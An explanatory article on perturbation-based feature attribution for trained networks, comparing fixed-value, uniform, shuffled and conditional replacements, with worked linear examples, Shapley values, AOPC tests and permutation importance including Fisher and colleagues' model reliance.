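# Feature attribution for deep networks by permutation, uniform replacement and altered activations

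## What it means to remove a feature from a trained network

Feature attribution explains a trained model by assigning each input feature a number that represents how much the model's output or accuracy depends on it. A feature may be a pixel in a scan, a word in a review or a column in a patient's record. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, define an attribution method as any rule that takes an input and a function and returns one real number per feature. This definition doesn't specify how to compute the numbers, and researchers have proposed dozens of methods.

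Perturbation-based methods compute attributions by changing a feature, running the network again and measuring the difference in its output. In *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) say this approach estimates a feature's effect directly, but warn that it is slow when there are many features to test and can take hours for a single image.

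When researchers say they remove a feature from a trained deep network, they nearly always replace its value with another one, because the network is a function of a fixed list of numbers. Its first layer multiplies each number by learned weights and adds up the results, so it cannot process an empty slot. Setting the feature to zero does not make it blank either. Depending on how the engineers scaled the data, zero may stand for a black pixel, a freezing temperature or an exactly average income.

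One way to remove a feature is to train a second network without it and compare the two. But the second network may have learned to rely on other features instead, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the original works. Another way is to blank out features at random during training, so that the network learns to treat a placeholder as "missing". Both methods require control over training. If the network is already trained, an analyst can only replace the feature's values with others.

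In an early and influential version from image classification, Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across photographs to test whether the network located the object or relied on its surroundings. At each position, they recorded the probability that the network gave to the correct class. On a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face sharply lowered the probability of "pomeranian", and if the ball was still in view, the most probable label became "tennis ball". On a picture of a car, the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel. According to *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016), a 2014 follow-up replaced the grey square with a patch of random pixel values. The size of the patch also matters. When Ancona and colleagues repeated the procedure with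 squares of different sizes, the scores concentrated on the main subject only for the bigger ones.

A placeholder can also distort the prediction. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a brain scan that a vision model correctly classified as "tumor". When they blacked out parts of the image irrelevant to the diagnosis, the prediction flipped to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. A systematic shift in predictions caused by the replacement itself, rather than by the lost information, is called missingness bias.

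### Two scores and a replacement distribution

Let f be the trained network, x = (x1, …, xd) an example with d features, and j the index of the feature under study. To remove feature j, the analyst replaces xj with a value z drawn from a replacement distribution q and leaves the other features unchanged. The altered example is written x′. The distribution q may be a single fixed value.

The local score for one example is the change in output, f(x) − f(x′), averaged over many draws of z if q is random. For a classifier, the output is usually the probability of one class. Increases and decreases can cancel in an average, so analysts who want only the size of the effect square each change before averaging.

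The global score describes a whole dataset. It needs the true label y of each example and a loss, which is a measure of how far the network's output lies from that label. The score is the average loss with feature j replaced, minus the average loss with the data intact. The two scores can come apart. Suppose a network has picked up a feature that has no relation to the label. Shuffling that feature across examples changes individual outputs, perhaps by a lot, while the average loss hardly moves, because the shuffled values are no worse a guide than the real ones were. (Researchers run the same kind of experiment on activations, the numbers a network computes internally; Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, regard the two as fundamentally similar.)

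The choice of q determines what it means for a feature to be absent. Besides fixed values and uniform draws, which give every value in a chosen range the same probability, common choices are the feature's marginal and conditional distributions. The marginal distribution is how the feature's values are distributed when all other features are ignored. Shuffling the feature's column in the dataset, so that each example receives the value of another example at random, draws from this distribution. The conditional distribution is how the feature's values are distributed among examples that share the same values of the other features. For example, if a table lists adults' heights and weights and we replace the weight of someone 1.95 metres tall, a marginal draw might give 45 kilograms, since some adults weigh that, while a conditional draw would give a weight that people of that height actually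 have.

Marginal and conditional draws are equivalent if features are independent of one another. Otherwise, they lead to different attributions, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. They conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and they ask researchers to report those assumptions along with the scores.

The tall person of 45 kilograms is an off-distribution input, because the training data would almost never combine these two values, though each is ordinary enough on its own. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, note that marginal replacement breaks the dependencies between features and so evaluates the network in sparsely sampled or unseen regions of the input space. Predictions there are extrapolations that training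 has done little to constrain, which is the main argument for conditional replacement. However, the true conditional distribution is unknown, and estimating it is often hard.

### The replacement is a separate choice

Published methods are presented whole, which makes it easy to overlook how each one replaces the features it removes. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, analysed 26 methods and found that three decisions specify each one: how to remove features, which behaviour of the model to measure, and how to summarise the measurements as a result for each feature. The options for these decisions can be combined freely, and in their experiments they built more than 60 new methods by recombining them.

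One account of removal starts from a function that gives an output for any subset S of the features and does not depend on the values of the features outside S. Some popular techniques don't meet this requirement. Blurring part of an image, for example, leaves large, smooth shapes such as mountains recognisable, so the output still depends on what the analyst meant to remove. Replacing the removed features with grey squares, or with draws from a uniform, marginal or conditional distribution, does meet it.

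The measured behaviour may be the prediction for one example or the loss over a dataset, which correspond to the local and global scores above. The value u(S) is that quantity when the network has only the features in S, with the loss negated so that higher is better. The simplest score for feature j is u(all) − u(all except j), which takes one removal per feature. But if two features carry the same information and the replacement preserves the dependence between them, removing either one alone may change little, so both can score near zero even though together they matter a great deal.

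The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, deals with this by considering every starting point. Begin with no features revealed, reveal them one at a time in some order, and note how much u changes when feature j arrives. The Shapley value of j is the average of that change over all possible orders. With two features there are two orders, so the value of feature 1 is

½ [u({1}) − u(∅)] + ½ [u({1, 2}) − u({2})],

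where ∅ stands for no features at all. The values of all the features add up exactly to the difference between u with everything revealed and u with nothing revealed. An exact calculation has to evaluate u on all 2^d subsets, over a million for 20 features, so in practice analysts estimate it from a sample of orders or subsets.

Seven of the methods in the survey by Covert and colleagues show how the parts combine:

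| Method | Replacement | Behaviour measured | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | zero (grey patch) | one prediction | remove one feature |
| PredDiff | conditional | one prediction | remove one feature |
| Permutation test | marginal (shuffling) | loss over the dataset | remove one feature |
| Conditional permutation test | conditional | loss over the dataset | remove one feature |
| IME, 2010 version | uniform | one prediction | Shapley value |
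| KernelSHAP | marginal | one prediction | Shapley value |
| SAGE | conditional | loss over the dataset | Shapley value |

Occlusion and PredDiff differ only in what replaces the removed feature. The same is true of the two permutation tests, and of IME and KernelSHAP. A method's label also does not always match what its software does. Fumagalli and colleagues, for example, describe SAGE as conditional in theory and marginal in practice.

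### Five replacements for one linear function

A small example isolates the effect of the replacement. The network computes f(x) = x1 and ignores x2. Both features are standard normal, and their correlation is 0.9. A feature's score is the average squared change in output when the analyst replaces that feature and keeps the other.

| Replacement | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean value | 1 | 0 |
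| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 1.33 | 0 |
| Uniform between −3 and 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Shuffling | 2 | 0 |
| Conditional draw | 0.38 | 0 |

The scores for x2 are zero because f never uses x2. When a new value Z replaces x1, the output changes by x1 − Z, so the score for x1 is the average of (x1 − Z)². If Z is independent of x1 and has mean m and variance v, that average is 1 + v + m², where 1 is the variance of x1 and m² is the squared distance between the means of x1 and Z.

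- The mean value is always 0, so v = 0 and m = 0, and the score is 1.
- A uniform distribution has a variance of its width squared divided by 12. Between 0 and 1 this gives v = 1/12 and m = 1/2, and the score is 1 + 1/12 + 1/4 = 1.33.
- Between −3 and 3 the width is 6, so v = 36/12 = 3 and m = 0, and the score is 4.
- A shuffled value comes from the same distribution as x1, so v = 1 and m = 0, and the score is 2.

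A conditional draw is not independent of x1, since both depend on x2. Among examples with a given x2, x1 follows a normal distribution with mean 0.9 · x2 and variance 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. The original value and its replacement are independent draws from that distribution, so their average squared difference is twice the variance, or 0.38.

Scores for the same feature of the same function thus range from 0.38 to 4, and none of the spread comes from error in the model. Shuffling can create unusual inputs: an example with x1 = 2 and x2 = 2 may receive x1 = −2, which is more than eight standard deviations from the expected value of x1 given x2. But f is linear and extrapolates perfectly, so its output is as correct for that input as for any other. If the label is x1 plus unpredictable noise, f is the best possible predictor, and each number in the table is also the rise in mean squared error from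 that replacement.

The scores differ because they measure different quantities. Replacing x1 with its mean measures how far outputs lie from the average output, and shuffling measures how far apart the outputs of two random examples lie. Drawing x1 conditional on x2 measures how much x1 still varies once x2 is known, which is not much at a correlation of 0.9. The uniform scores depend on the range the analyst picked. For draws between −a and a, the score is 1 + a²/3, which grows without limit as the range widens.

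The order of squaring and averaging also matters. If an analyst averages the output over many draws before squaring the difference, v drops out and shuffling scores 1, the same as inserting the mean value. This is an instance of a theorem by Fumagalli and colleagues that, for a linear function, averaging outputs over marginal draws is equivalent to inserting the mean. The uniform scores fall to 1.25 and 1, and the conditional score halves to 0.19. The gap between 1 and 2 in the table therefore reflects the randomness of individual draws, which only some methods average out.

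With several active features, the replacement can also change their ranking. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) discusses a common test of attributions, in which the analyst removes features in order of score and measures how fast the output falls. For a linear model, the best order ranks features by weight times value if removal means setting them to zero, and by weight alone if it means adding uniform noise. Ancona and colleagues use a linear model that predicts someone's capital in ten years as 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second. For a person who puts 1,000 into the first and 50 into the second, the products are 1,050 and 500, so the first investment ranks higher when features are set to zero. The second ranks higher when noise is added, because its weight is larger.

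The network ignores x2, but whether x2 scores zero depends on how the effects of removal are summarized. Taimeskhanov and Garreau write that researchers often require an attribution to give zero to a feature with no effect on the output. Removing one feature at a time meets this requirement under all five replacements. The Shapley value meets it under the first four but not under conditional replacement. When only x2 is known, the expected output is 0.9 · x2, because x2 is informative about x1. When x1 is known, x2 adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders in which the features can be added gives x2 a Shapley value of 0.45 · x2.

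Fumagalli and colleagues observed the same pattern in a simulation with four normally distributed features, one of which had no influence on the target. They fitted a model of the correct form, so misspecification did not affect the results. With uncorrelated features, the fixed-value, marginal and conditional scores agreed. With a correlation of 0.9 and conditional replacement, revealing any single feature alone had an equally large effect, even if it was the irrelevant one, while removing any single feature from the full set had only a small effect.

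## Replacing a feature with uniform random values

A uniform draw requires less knowledge of the data than the other replacements in the linear example. The analyst needs only a range for each feature, not a dataset to shuffle or an estimate of how the features depend on one another. The procedure for one example has four steps.

1. Choose a lower and an upper limit for feature j. For continuous features, Covert and colleagues describe a convention of using the feature's extreme values. A categorical feature has a list of possible values instead, each with the same probability.
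2. Draw a value z uniformly between the limits and put it in place of xj.
3. Run the network on the altered example and record the change in output.
4. Repeat with fresh draws and average the changes.

If the output is a probability, its standard deviation across draws is at most 0.5, so the standard error of the average over K draws is at most 0.5/√K. This bound is 0.05 for 100 draws and 0.01 for 2,500.

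The main advantage of this method is that it gives every value in the feature's range equal weight. Setting a feature to zero or to its mean tests only one value, to which the network may happen to react strongly or not at all, and shuffling mostly tests common values. Uniform replacement is therefore a stricter test of irrelevance. If the average squared change is zero, a continuous network gives the same output for every value in the range, so any other replacement within that range would also score zero. A high score does not imply that other replacements would score high, because it may come entirely from values that never occur in practice.

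### Early uses

Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, adopted uniform replacement to avoid retraining. An earlier version of their method trained a separate classifier for every subset of features. The new version trained one classifier, held the features in a subset S at the example's values, and averaged the output over all possible combinations of the other features. They then computed Shapley values from these averages. They weighted every combination equally to make "no assumption about the prior relevance of individual feature values".

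They illustrate the method with a classifier that computes x1 OR x2 for two binary features, when both are 1. If only one feature is random, the output is still 1, so removing features one at a time gives both a score of zero. If both are random, three of the four combinations give 1, and the average output is 3/4. Revealing either feature raises it to 1. The Shapley values divide the total increase of 1/4 equally, so each feature gets 1/8. Sarpong and Commey write that occluding a patch gives an unbiased estimate of its Shapley value if the patch is independent of the rest of the input. The OR example is an exception, because the uniform draws are independent but removing one feature gives a score of 0, while its Shapley value is 1/8.

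For larger numbers of features, Štrumbelj and Kononenko estimate the Shapley value of feature j by sampling. For each sample, they pick a random order of the features and a random point y from the whole feature space. They then build two inputs that both take the example's values for the features before j in the order and y's values for those after it. The inputs differ only in feature j, which has the example's value in one and y's value in the other. The average difference in output over many samples is an unbiased estimate of the Shapley value. They calculate that bringing 99% of estimates within 0.01 of the true value takes about 65,000 samples per feature in the worst case, however many features there are. In their experiments, about 1,000 samples gave a reasonably small error, and with more than 10,000 the estimates were very close to the exact values.

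They ran the method on eight kinds of classifier, including a neural network, and 23 datasets. Most explanations took less than a minute, but on a dataset with 279 features one could take more than an hour. These tests measure how well sampling approximates the uniform average, but they are not evidence that the uniform average is the right quantity, because the exact values used the same uniform weights. Some of the datasets were also unusually favourable. Each of the three Monks datasets contains all 432 possible combinations of six features exactly once, so uniform draws match the data perfectly, which is rare in real datasets.

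Uniform noise became known in image classification as a way to test attributions that other methods had produced. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, compared heatmaps, which display the attribution of each pixel as a colour. They divided each image into regions of 9 by 9 pixels and ranked them by their heatmap scores. Starting with the highest-ranked region, they overwrote one region after another with uniform random values and recorded the classifier's score for its original prediction. They did this for 100 regions, or 15.7% of the image. If x(k) is the image after k replacements and L is the number of replacements, the heatmap's result is

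AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · average over images of Σ [f(x(0)) − f(x(k))], with k running from 0 to L.

AOPC stands for "area over the perturbation curve". The area is larger when a heatmap ranks the most influential regions first, because the score then falls early.

Samek and colleagues used 5,040 images from each of three datasets and repeated the procedure 10 times to reduce the effect of chance. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network and divides it among the neurons of each layer, had the largest area on all three datasets. Deconvolution came second, and heatmaps based on gradients, which measure the effect of tiny changes to a pixel, came last. On one dataset, the gradient heatmaps did worse than a random ranking.

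The researchers chose uniform noise because they did not want results that apply only to one specialised way of removing information. They consider a region highly relevant if replacing its content "in arbitrary ways" lowers the score. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) add that random colours destroy a pixel's correlation with its neighbours as well as its own content. They tested heatmaps on small photographs using both uniform noise and the dataset's mean colour. They remark that researchers had mostly not explained their choice of replacement, and found that such differences between tests can significantly affect how accurate a heatmap appears to be.

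Suresh, Hunt and colleagues (2017), in *Clinical Intervention Prediction and Understanding using Deep Networks*, applied the idea to hospital records. From 34,148 stays in intensive care, they trained an LSTM, a network that processes a sequence one step at a time. It received six hours of a patient's data and predicted whether a treatment would start, stop or continue unchanged during a four-hour window that began six hours later. To score a feature, they replaced it with uniform noise between 0 and 1, the scale to which they had converted the raw measurements. They then measured the fall in AUC, the probability that the network ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The largest falls varied a lot between tasks:

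| Treatment | Predicting its start | Predicting its end |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical ventilation | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) | 0.16 | under 0.02 |
| Non-invasive ventilation | 0.14 | 0.01 |

For mechanical ventilation, the same five features scored highest in both tasks: pH, sodium, lactate, haemoglobin and potassium. Suresh and colleagues consider this sensible because doctors use these values to assess a patient's stability. For non-invasive ventilation, the topics of the clinical notes scored higher than physiological measurements.

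Replacing a feature barely reduced the network's performance at predicting when vasopressors would be stopped. This is more likely because several features carry the same information, so the network can do without any one of them, than because stopping is hard to predict. The paper relates the tiny drops to earlier evidence of that difficulty, but its network predicted stopping with an AUC of 0.91, compared with about 0.77 for starting the drugs.

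### The range and the weights

A uniform score is meaningful only if the range used to compute it is meaningful. In the linear example, the score of x1 grew without limit as the range widened. If the range is set by the extreme values in the data, a single outlier can determine the score. Suppose that all incomes in a dataset lie between 1,000 and 200,000, apart from one of 10 million. About 98% of uniform draws between the extremes are then above 200,000, where the network's training data contain only one person.

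The result also depends on the scale used for the feature. If the engineers give the network the logarithm of income, only 42% of draws between the same two extremes are above 200,000. Both distributions are uniform on their own scales, but they produce different typical incomes. Štrumbelj and Kononenko's claim to make no assumption about the relevance of values is therefore true only once someone has chosen a scale. The claim is most convincing for features with few possible values, such as those in the OR example.

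Continuous noise is a poor fit for discrete features. If a network receives a patient's sex as 0 or 1, a uniform draw between 0 and 1 gives a number like 0.37, which never occurs in the data.

Equal weights cause more trouble when most examples share one value. Take a feature that is zero in 95% of examples and evenly spread between 0 and 1 in the rest, and a network that simply outputs this feature. A uniform draw is practically never zero, so replacing the feature nearly always inserts something that was absent. The average squared change is 1/3 for examples with a zero and 1/6 for the others, which gives

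0.95 · 1/3 + 0.05 · 1/6 = 0.325.

More than 97% of this score comes from examples in which the feature was originally zero. Shuffling gives a score of 0.032, about a tenth as much, because it usually exchanges one zero for another. The score of 0.325 from uniform replacement correctly indicates that the network would react if the feature were present, but it greatly overstates how much the feature contributes to predictions on real data.

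The hospital records may have contained features of this kind. Suresh and colleagues summarised the clinical notes as proportions of 50 topics. These proportions add up to 1, so they average 0.02, whereas uniform noise between 0 and 1 averages 0.5. Unless the researchers rescaled these columns, replacing a topic's proportion with noise made it look, on average, as if half of a patient's notes were about that topic. This could have raised the topics' scores relative to those of vital signs, and may partly explain the result for non-invasive ventilation.

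The distortion grows when the analyst replaces many features at once. If each of 100 features is zero in 95% of examples, an example has about five nonzero values on average. The Shapley calculation starts from an input in which every feature is random, and uniform draws make all 100 nonzero.

### Empty regions of the box

Uniform replacement gives equal weight to every point in the box formed by the features' ranges. This is reasonable if the features can vary independently, but in most data they can't. For example, 20 features on a scale from 0 to 1 might form ten pairs, such as measurements of the same quantity an hour apart. Suppose the two values in a pair never differ by more than 0.1 in the data. Two uniform draws are that close with probability 1 − 0.9², or 19%. All ten pairs are that close with probability 0.19¹⁰, or about six in 100 million. An average over the whole box, like the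 one at the start of Štrumbelj and Kononenko's calculation, would therefore describe the network almost entirely on inputs unlike any in the data.

Replacing one feature at a time does less damage because it can break up only one pair. Even so, at least 80% of the draws will be too far from the pair's other member. *What went wrong and when?* (Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues, 2020) calls the method of Suresh and colleagues Feature Occlusion and introduces a variant that draws from the feature's observed values to avoid such noise.

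A simple rule such as OR gives sensible answers everywhere in the box, but training constrains a deep network mainly near the training data. Samek and colleagues discuss a related problem. Their classifier was trained on MIT Places, a collection of photographs, and gradient heatmaps did worse than a random ranking on images from a different collection, SUN397. The researchers suggest that these images lay in an area where the network "has not been trained properly", so its gradients there were uninformative. They make this point only about gradients, but photographs with 100 squares of random noise are probably even less like the training data than ordinary photographs from another collection.

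### What a noise patch looks like to a network

Samek and colleagues wanted to test arbitrary changes, but patches of independent noise are all much alike. A patch of 9 by 9 pixels with three colour channels requires 243 draws. On a scale from 0 to 1, each draw has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1/√12, or 0.289. The average brightness of the patch has a standard deviation of

0.289 / √243 ≈ 0.019.

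About 95% of patches therefore have an average brightness between 0.46 and 0.54, and fewer than one in ten million falls below 0.4. In practice, every patch is mid-grey on average, although the procedure could in principle produce a black, white or bright red one.

When a region of an image is filled with independent uniform random values, neighbouring pixels differ on average by a third of the full range in each colour channel. In photographs, neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours except at edges. The first layers of an image classifier compute weighted sums over small groups of pixels. A filter that averages its inputs gives almost the same output for noise as for plain grey, but one that detects differences between neighbours responds strongly throughout the region. The fall in the classifier's score therefore combines the loss of the original content with the effect of a texture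 that photographs do not contain. An analyst can estimate the effect of the texture by comparing this fall with the one produced by covering the same region with plain grey, which hides the same content without adding the texture.

One random colour can also be drawn for the whole region. The average brightness then depends on three draws instead of 243, and its standard deviation is 0.167, nine times as large, so dark and bright patches do occur. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) compares eight ways of colouring segments of an image, including fixed colours such as black, white and red. Choosing a random colour for each segment hid information from the classifier, with no apparent disadvantage compared with a single fixed colour. Filling each segment with its own mean colour hid less, especially when the segments were small and fairly uniform. This supports using random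 colours to remove content, but the experiment measured how much predictions changed, and the sharp edges that the new colours create can also make that change larger.

*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) examines this ambiguity by replacing pixels with zeros or random noise. It concludes that both the lost information and the unnatural appearance of the altered images lower the classifier's score. Other alterations cause the same problem. In *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025), classifiers changed their predictions when researchers deleted, blurred or averaged randomly chosen pixels, although most of the image content remained.

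### Uses in 2025 and 2026

Uniform replacement is still used, mostly as a baseline or as one of several tests. In *TIMING*, Jang, Kim and Yang (2025) compare their attributions for time series with those of 13 methods, including Feature Occlusion, which they describe as replacing values with zeros or uniform noise. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) reports tests that apply uniform noise between −1 and 1, the range to which the researchers had scaled the pixels, to square patches of an image, and another test that uses grey. The researchers note that any choice of perturbation biases the evaluation, so they interpret the results as specific to their protocol.

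Many recent image studies use replacements other than uniform random values. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, a review from 2020, filled removed pixels by inpainting, which estimates them from their surroundings, to avoid visible artefacts. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) uses the average colour of the training images in its tests of attributions, and *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its test results over black, mean-coloured and blurred replacements. The method in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) learns from images altered with zeros, blur or random noise, but the noise follows a normal distribution, so values near the centre are more likely than extreme ones.

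*MambaLIFT* (2026) used mean-colour replacement as its main test, chosen in advance, and repeated the comparison with blurred pixels because the results depend on the replacement. Its method outperformed integrated gradients, a common gradient-based alternative, in both tests. Such agreement makes it less likely that a ranking of methods is an artefact of one replacement, although both replacements could still bias the ranking in the same direction.

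## Shuffling a feature's values across examples

Shuffling replaces each of the feature's values with one from another example in the dataset, so the analyst doesn't have to choose a range. The shuffled values no longer carry any information about the labels, and the resulting rise in the model's average loss is the feature's permutation importance.

### Origins in random forests

*Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001) introduced the method to study random forests, which are models that consist of many decision trees. Each tree is trained on a random sample of the examples, and the forest predicts the class with the most votes. The examples missing from a tree's sample are its "out-of-bag" examples. Breiman shuffled one feature's values among each tree's out-of-bag examples, collected the trees' votes and compared the winning class with the true one. The feature's score was the percentage increase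 in the error rate.

One dataset contained the votes of 435 members of the US Congress on 16 issues, and the forest predicted each member's party. Shuffling the votes on one issue tripled the error rate. A new forest that used only this issue had a test error of 4.3%, about the same as with all 16.

In a diabetes dataset, feature 2 had by far the highest score, followed by features 8 and 6. A forest with only feature 2 had an error of 29.7%, compared with 23.1% for all features. Adding feature 6 reduced the error to 26.4%, but adding feature 8 reduced it only to 29.4%. Breiman attributes this to feature 8 carrying some of the same information as feature 2. If two features are identical, the trees use both about equally often, and shuffling either one raises the error by the same amount. A new forest could do without one of them without losing accuracy. Permutation importance therefore measures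 how much an existing model uses a feature, and may greatly overstate how much accuracy a new model would lose without it.

An early version of *Permutation feature importance*, part of the manual for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, advises users to check a model's accuracy on new data before computing importance scores. A feature with a low score in a bad model could be very important in a good one.

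### The algorithm and a four-row example

Breiman shuffled the inputs of individual trees. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, shuffle the inputs of the whole model instead, which works for neural networks too. For a network f, a loss L and n examples with labels y, the score of feature j is

VI(j) = 1/n · Σ [L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ′)) − L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))], with i running from 1 to n.

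Here xᵢ′ is example i with the value of feature j from example π(i), where π is a random reordering of the numbers 1 to n. The algorithm has five steps:

1. Run the network on all n examples and record the average loss.
2. Shuffle the column of feature j, leaving the labels and the other columns alone.
3. Run the network again and subtract the original average loss from the new one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with fresh shuffles and average the results.
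5. Restore the column and go on to the next feature.

For n examples, d features and K shuffles of each feature, this method takes n(1 + dK) runs of the network. With 10,000 examples, 20 features and five shuffles, that is 1.01 million runs, or about 17 minutes at 1,000 examples per second.

The result of a single shuffle can depend heavily on chance. Suppose a dataset has four rows, in which x1 is 1, 2, 3 and 4, and f = 2x1 + x2 predicts the label perfectly. If a shuffle replaces a row's x1 with z, the error for that row is 2(x1 − z), whatever x2 is. The mean squared error after a shuffle is therefore four times the average squared change in x1.

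| x1 after the shuffle | Squared changes in x1 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 (unchanged) | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 (neighbours swapped) | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 |
| 2, 3, 4, 1 (cyclic shift) | 1, 1, 1, 9 | 12 |
| 3, 4, 1, 2 (halves swapped) | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 16 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 (reversed) | 9, 1, 1, 9 | 20 |

Each row receives each of the four values in six of the 24 possible shuffles, so the average over shuffles equals the average over the 16 combinations of a row and a value. The squared changes in these combinations add up to 40, so their average is 2.5, and the average mean squared error is 4 · 2.5 = 10.

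### The formula for linear models

For a linear model, the average over all shuffles has a simple formula. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, prove it for a least-squares fit f(x) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β_d x_d. Let eᵢ be the model's original error on example i, and let aᵢ be the difference between the example's value of feature j and the feature's mean. If example i receives the value of example π(i), its error becomes eᵢ + βⱼ(aᵢ − a_π(i)). Squaring this and subtracting eᵢ² gives the rise in loss:

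2βⱼeᵢ(aᵢ − a_π(i)) + βⱼ²(aᵢ − a_π(i))².

The first term contributes nothing to the expected total. In a least-squares fit, the errors on the training data sum to zero and are uncorrelated with any feature, so Σ eᵢaᵢ = 0. The expected value of a_π(i) is also zero, because each example is equally likely to receive any value in the column.

The squared difference in the second term expands to aᵢ² + a_π(i)² − 2aᵢa_π(i). Let S be the feature's sum of squared deviations, Σ aᵢ². The first two parts each add up to S, because shuffling changes only the order of the values. The expected value of the third part is zero. The expected total rise in loss is therefore

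2βⱼ²S.

In the four-row example, βⱼ is 2 and S is 2.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 2.25 = 5. The total is 2 · 4 · 5 = 40, or 10 per row.

The derivation also gives the size of the random error. If the model is perfect, one shuffle produces a total of 2βⱼ²S(1 − r), where r is the correlation between the original column and the shuffled one. Over all shuffles, r has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1). The standard deviation of a single shuffle's result is therefore 58% of the average for four rows and 1% for 10,001 rows.

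The formula does not include correlations between features, so two features with a correlation of 0.99 and equal coefficients score as high as two independent ones with the same variance, although either could nearly replace the other in a new model. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise* (2026) treats this as a defect, since one might expect a redundant feature to score low. It is an advantage if the aim is to describe the function the model computes.

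Fisher and colleagues give a more general formula for linear models not fitted by least squares. If the features are uncorrelated, the expected rise in squared error per example is 2βⱼbVar(xⱼ), where b is the slope of the best straight line for predicting the label from the feature. If the feature has no linear relation to the label, b and the score are both zero, even if the model gives the feature a large weight. If the model has the sign of the relation wrong, the score is negative, because shuffled values give a smaller expected error than the real ones.

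The results extend to additive models, in which each feature contributes its own curve, because shuffling a feature also shuffles its contributions. A deep network generally combines features in more complicated ways. Consider f = x1 · x2, where both features are standard normal. Replacing x1 with a shuffled value z changes the output by x2(x1 − z), so the effect depends on x2. Although f is correct for every input, the expected squared error after shuffling x1 rises from 2 when the features are independent to 3.62 when their correlation is 0.9.

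### Model reliance

Fisher and colleagues define model reliance as the expected loss when the feature's value comes from an independent example, divided by the ordinary expected loss. A value of 2 means the loss doubles, and a value of 1 means the model doesn't rely on the feature for its accuracy.

Fisher and colleagues chose a ratio so that results are comparable across problems with different scales. But a ratio can exaggerate the effect of shuffling when the original loss is small. If shuffling raises one network's error rate from 1% to 5% and another's from 20% to 24%, the model reliance is 5 for the first network and 1.2 for the second, although both make four more errors per hundred examples. In the four-row example, the original loss is zero, so the ratio is undefined. They note that the difference between the two losses is more stable when losses are small, and most of their results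 hold for it too.

The estimate of the numerator averages the loss over all n(n − 1) ways to give one example the feature value of a different example. It excludes an example's own value because that value still carries information about the label, which would bias the estimate towards the original loss. In the four-row example, this leaves 12 combinations instead of 16. The squared changes still add up to 40, so the estimate is 4 · 40/12 = 13.33. The increase from 10 to 13.33 is the same correction as dividing by n − 1 instead of n when estimating a variance from a sample.

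Using every pair removes the randomness of shuffling, but for 10,000 examples it takes almost 100 million runs of the network per feature. For linear models, Fisher and colleagues derive a shortcut whose computing time grows only in proportion to the number of examples. For other models, they suggest splitting the data in half and exchanging the feature's values between the halves, which takes one run per example. This estimate is also unbiased, but it depends on how the examples are split. For the four-row table, the estimate is 16.

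Averages over pairs belong to a class that statisticians call U-statistics, for which error bounds are available. Suppose that the loss always lies between 0 and B and that the analyst fixes the model before looking at the test data. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated difference in loss is then within about

(1 + 1/√2) · B · √(ln(4/δ)/n)

of its true value. For an error rate, B is 1, and with 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05 the bound is 0.036, or 3.6 percentage points. It holds for any network, however complicated, but it is too loose to rank features with similar scores.

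Fisher and colleagues also prove a bound that holds for all models in a class at once, which makes it possible to use the same data to train a model and measure its reliance on a feature. The bound loosens as the class becomes more flexible, so it is unlikely to be useful for large networks.

They also studied how much reliance varies between models that predict about equally well. They call the range from the lowest to the highest value "model class reliance". To study COMPAS, a proprietary system that predicts whether people will reoffend, they computed this range for models that predict COMPAS scores relatively well. They concluded that race, sex and possible proxies for them were probably not the dominant factors in the scores. Computing the range for neural networks was still an open problem when they wrote. A permutation score for one network therefore doesn't show whether another equally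 accurate network would use the same features.

### Shuffling within a batch

Deep-learning software usually processes examples in batches, and some tools shuffle only within a batch. Captum's *Feature Permutation* does this for networks in the PyTorch framework. It needs at least two examples in a batch, because a single example has no other example to swap values with.

Shuffling a feature within a batch draws its replacement values only from that batch. If the batch is a random sample, this adds only noise. But if an analyst loads the data hospital by hospital, each patient receives values from the same hospital, so differences between hospitals hardly affect the score. Shuffling the whole column before dividing the data into batches avoids this problem.

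In small batches, examples also keep their own values fairly often. Captum's source code draws a new order only if the entire batch is unchanged, so individual examples can stay in place. A random shuffle leaves one example in place on average, whatever the batch size, and in a batch of eight this lowers the average score by about an eighth. For a batch of n examples, multiplying the score by n/(n − 1) corrects this, which in the four-row example again turns 10 into 13.33.

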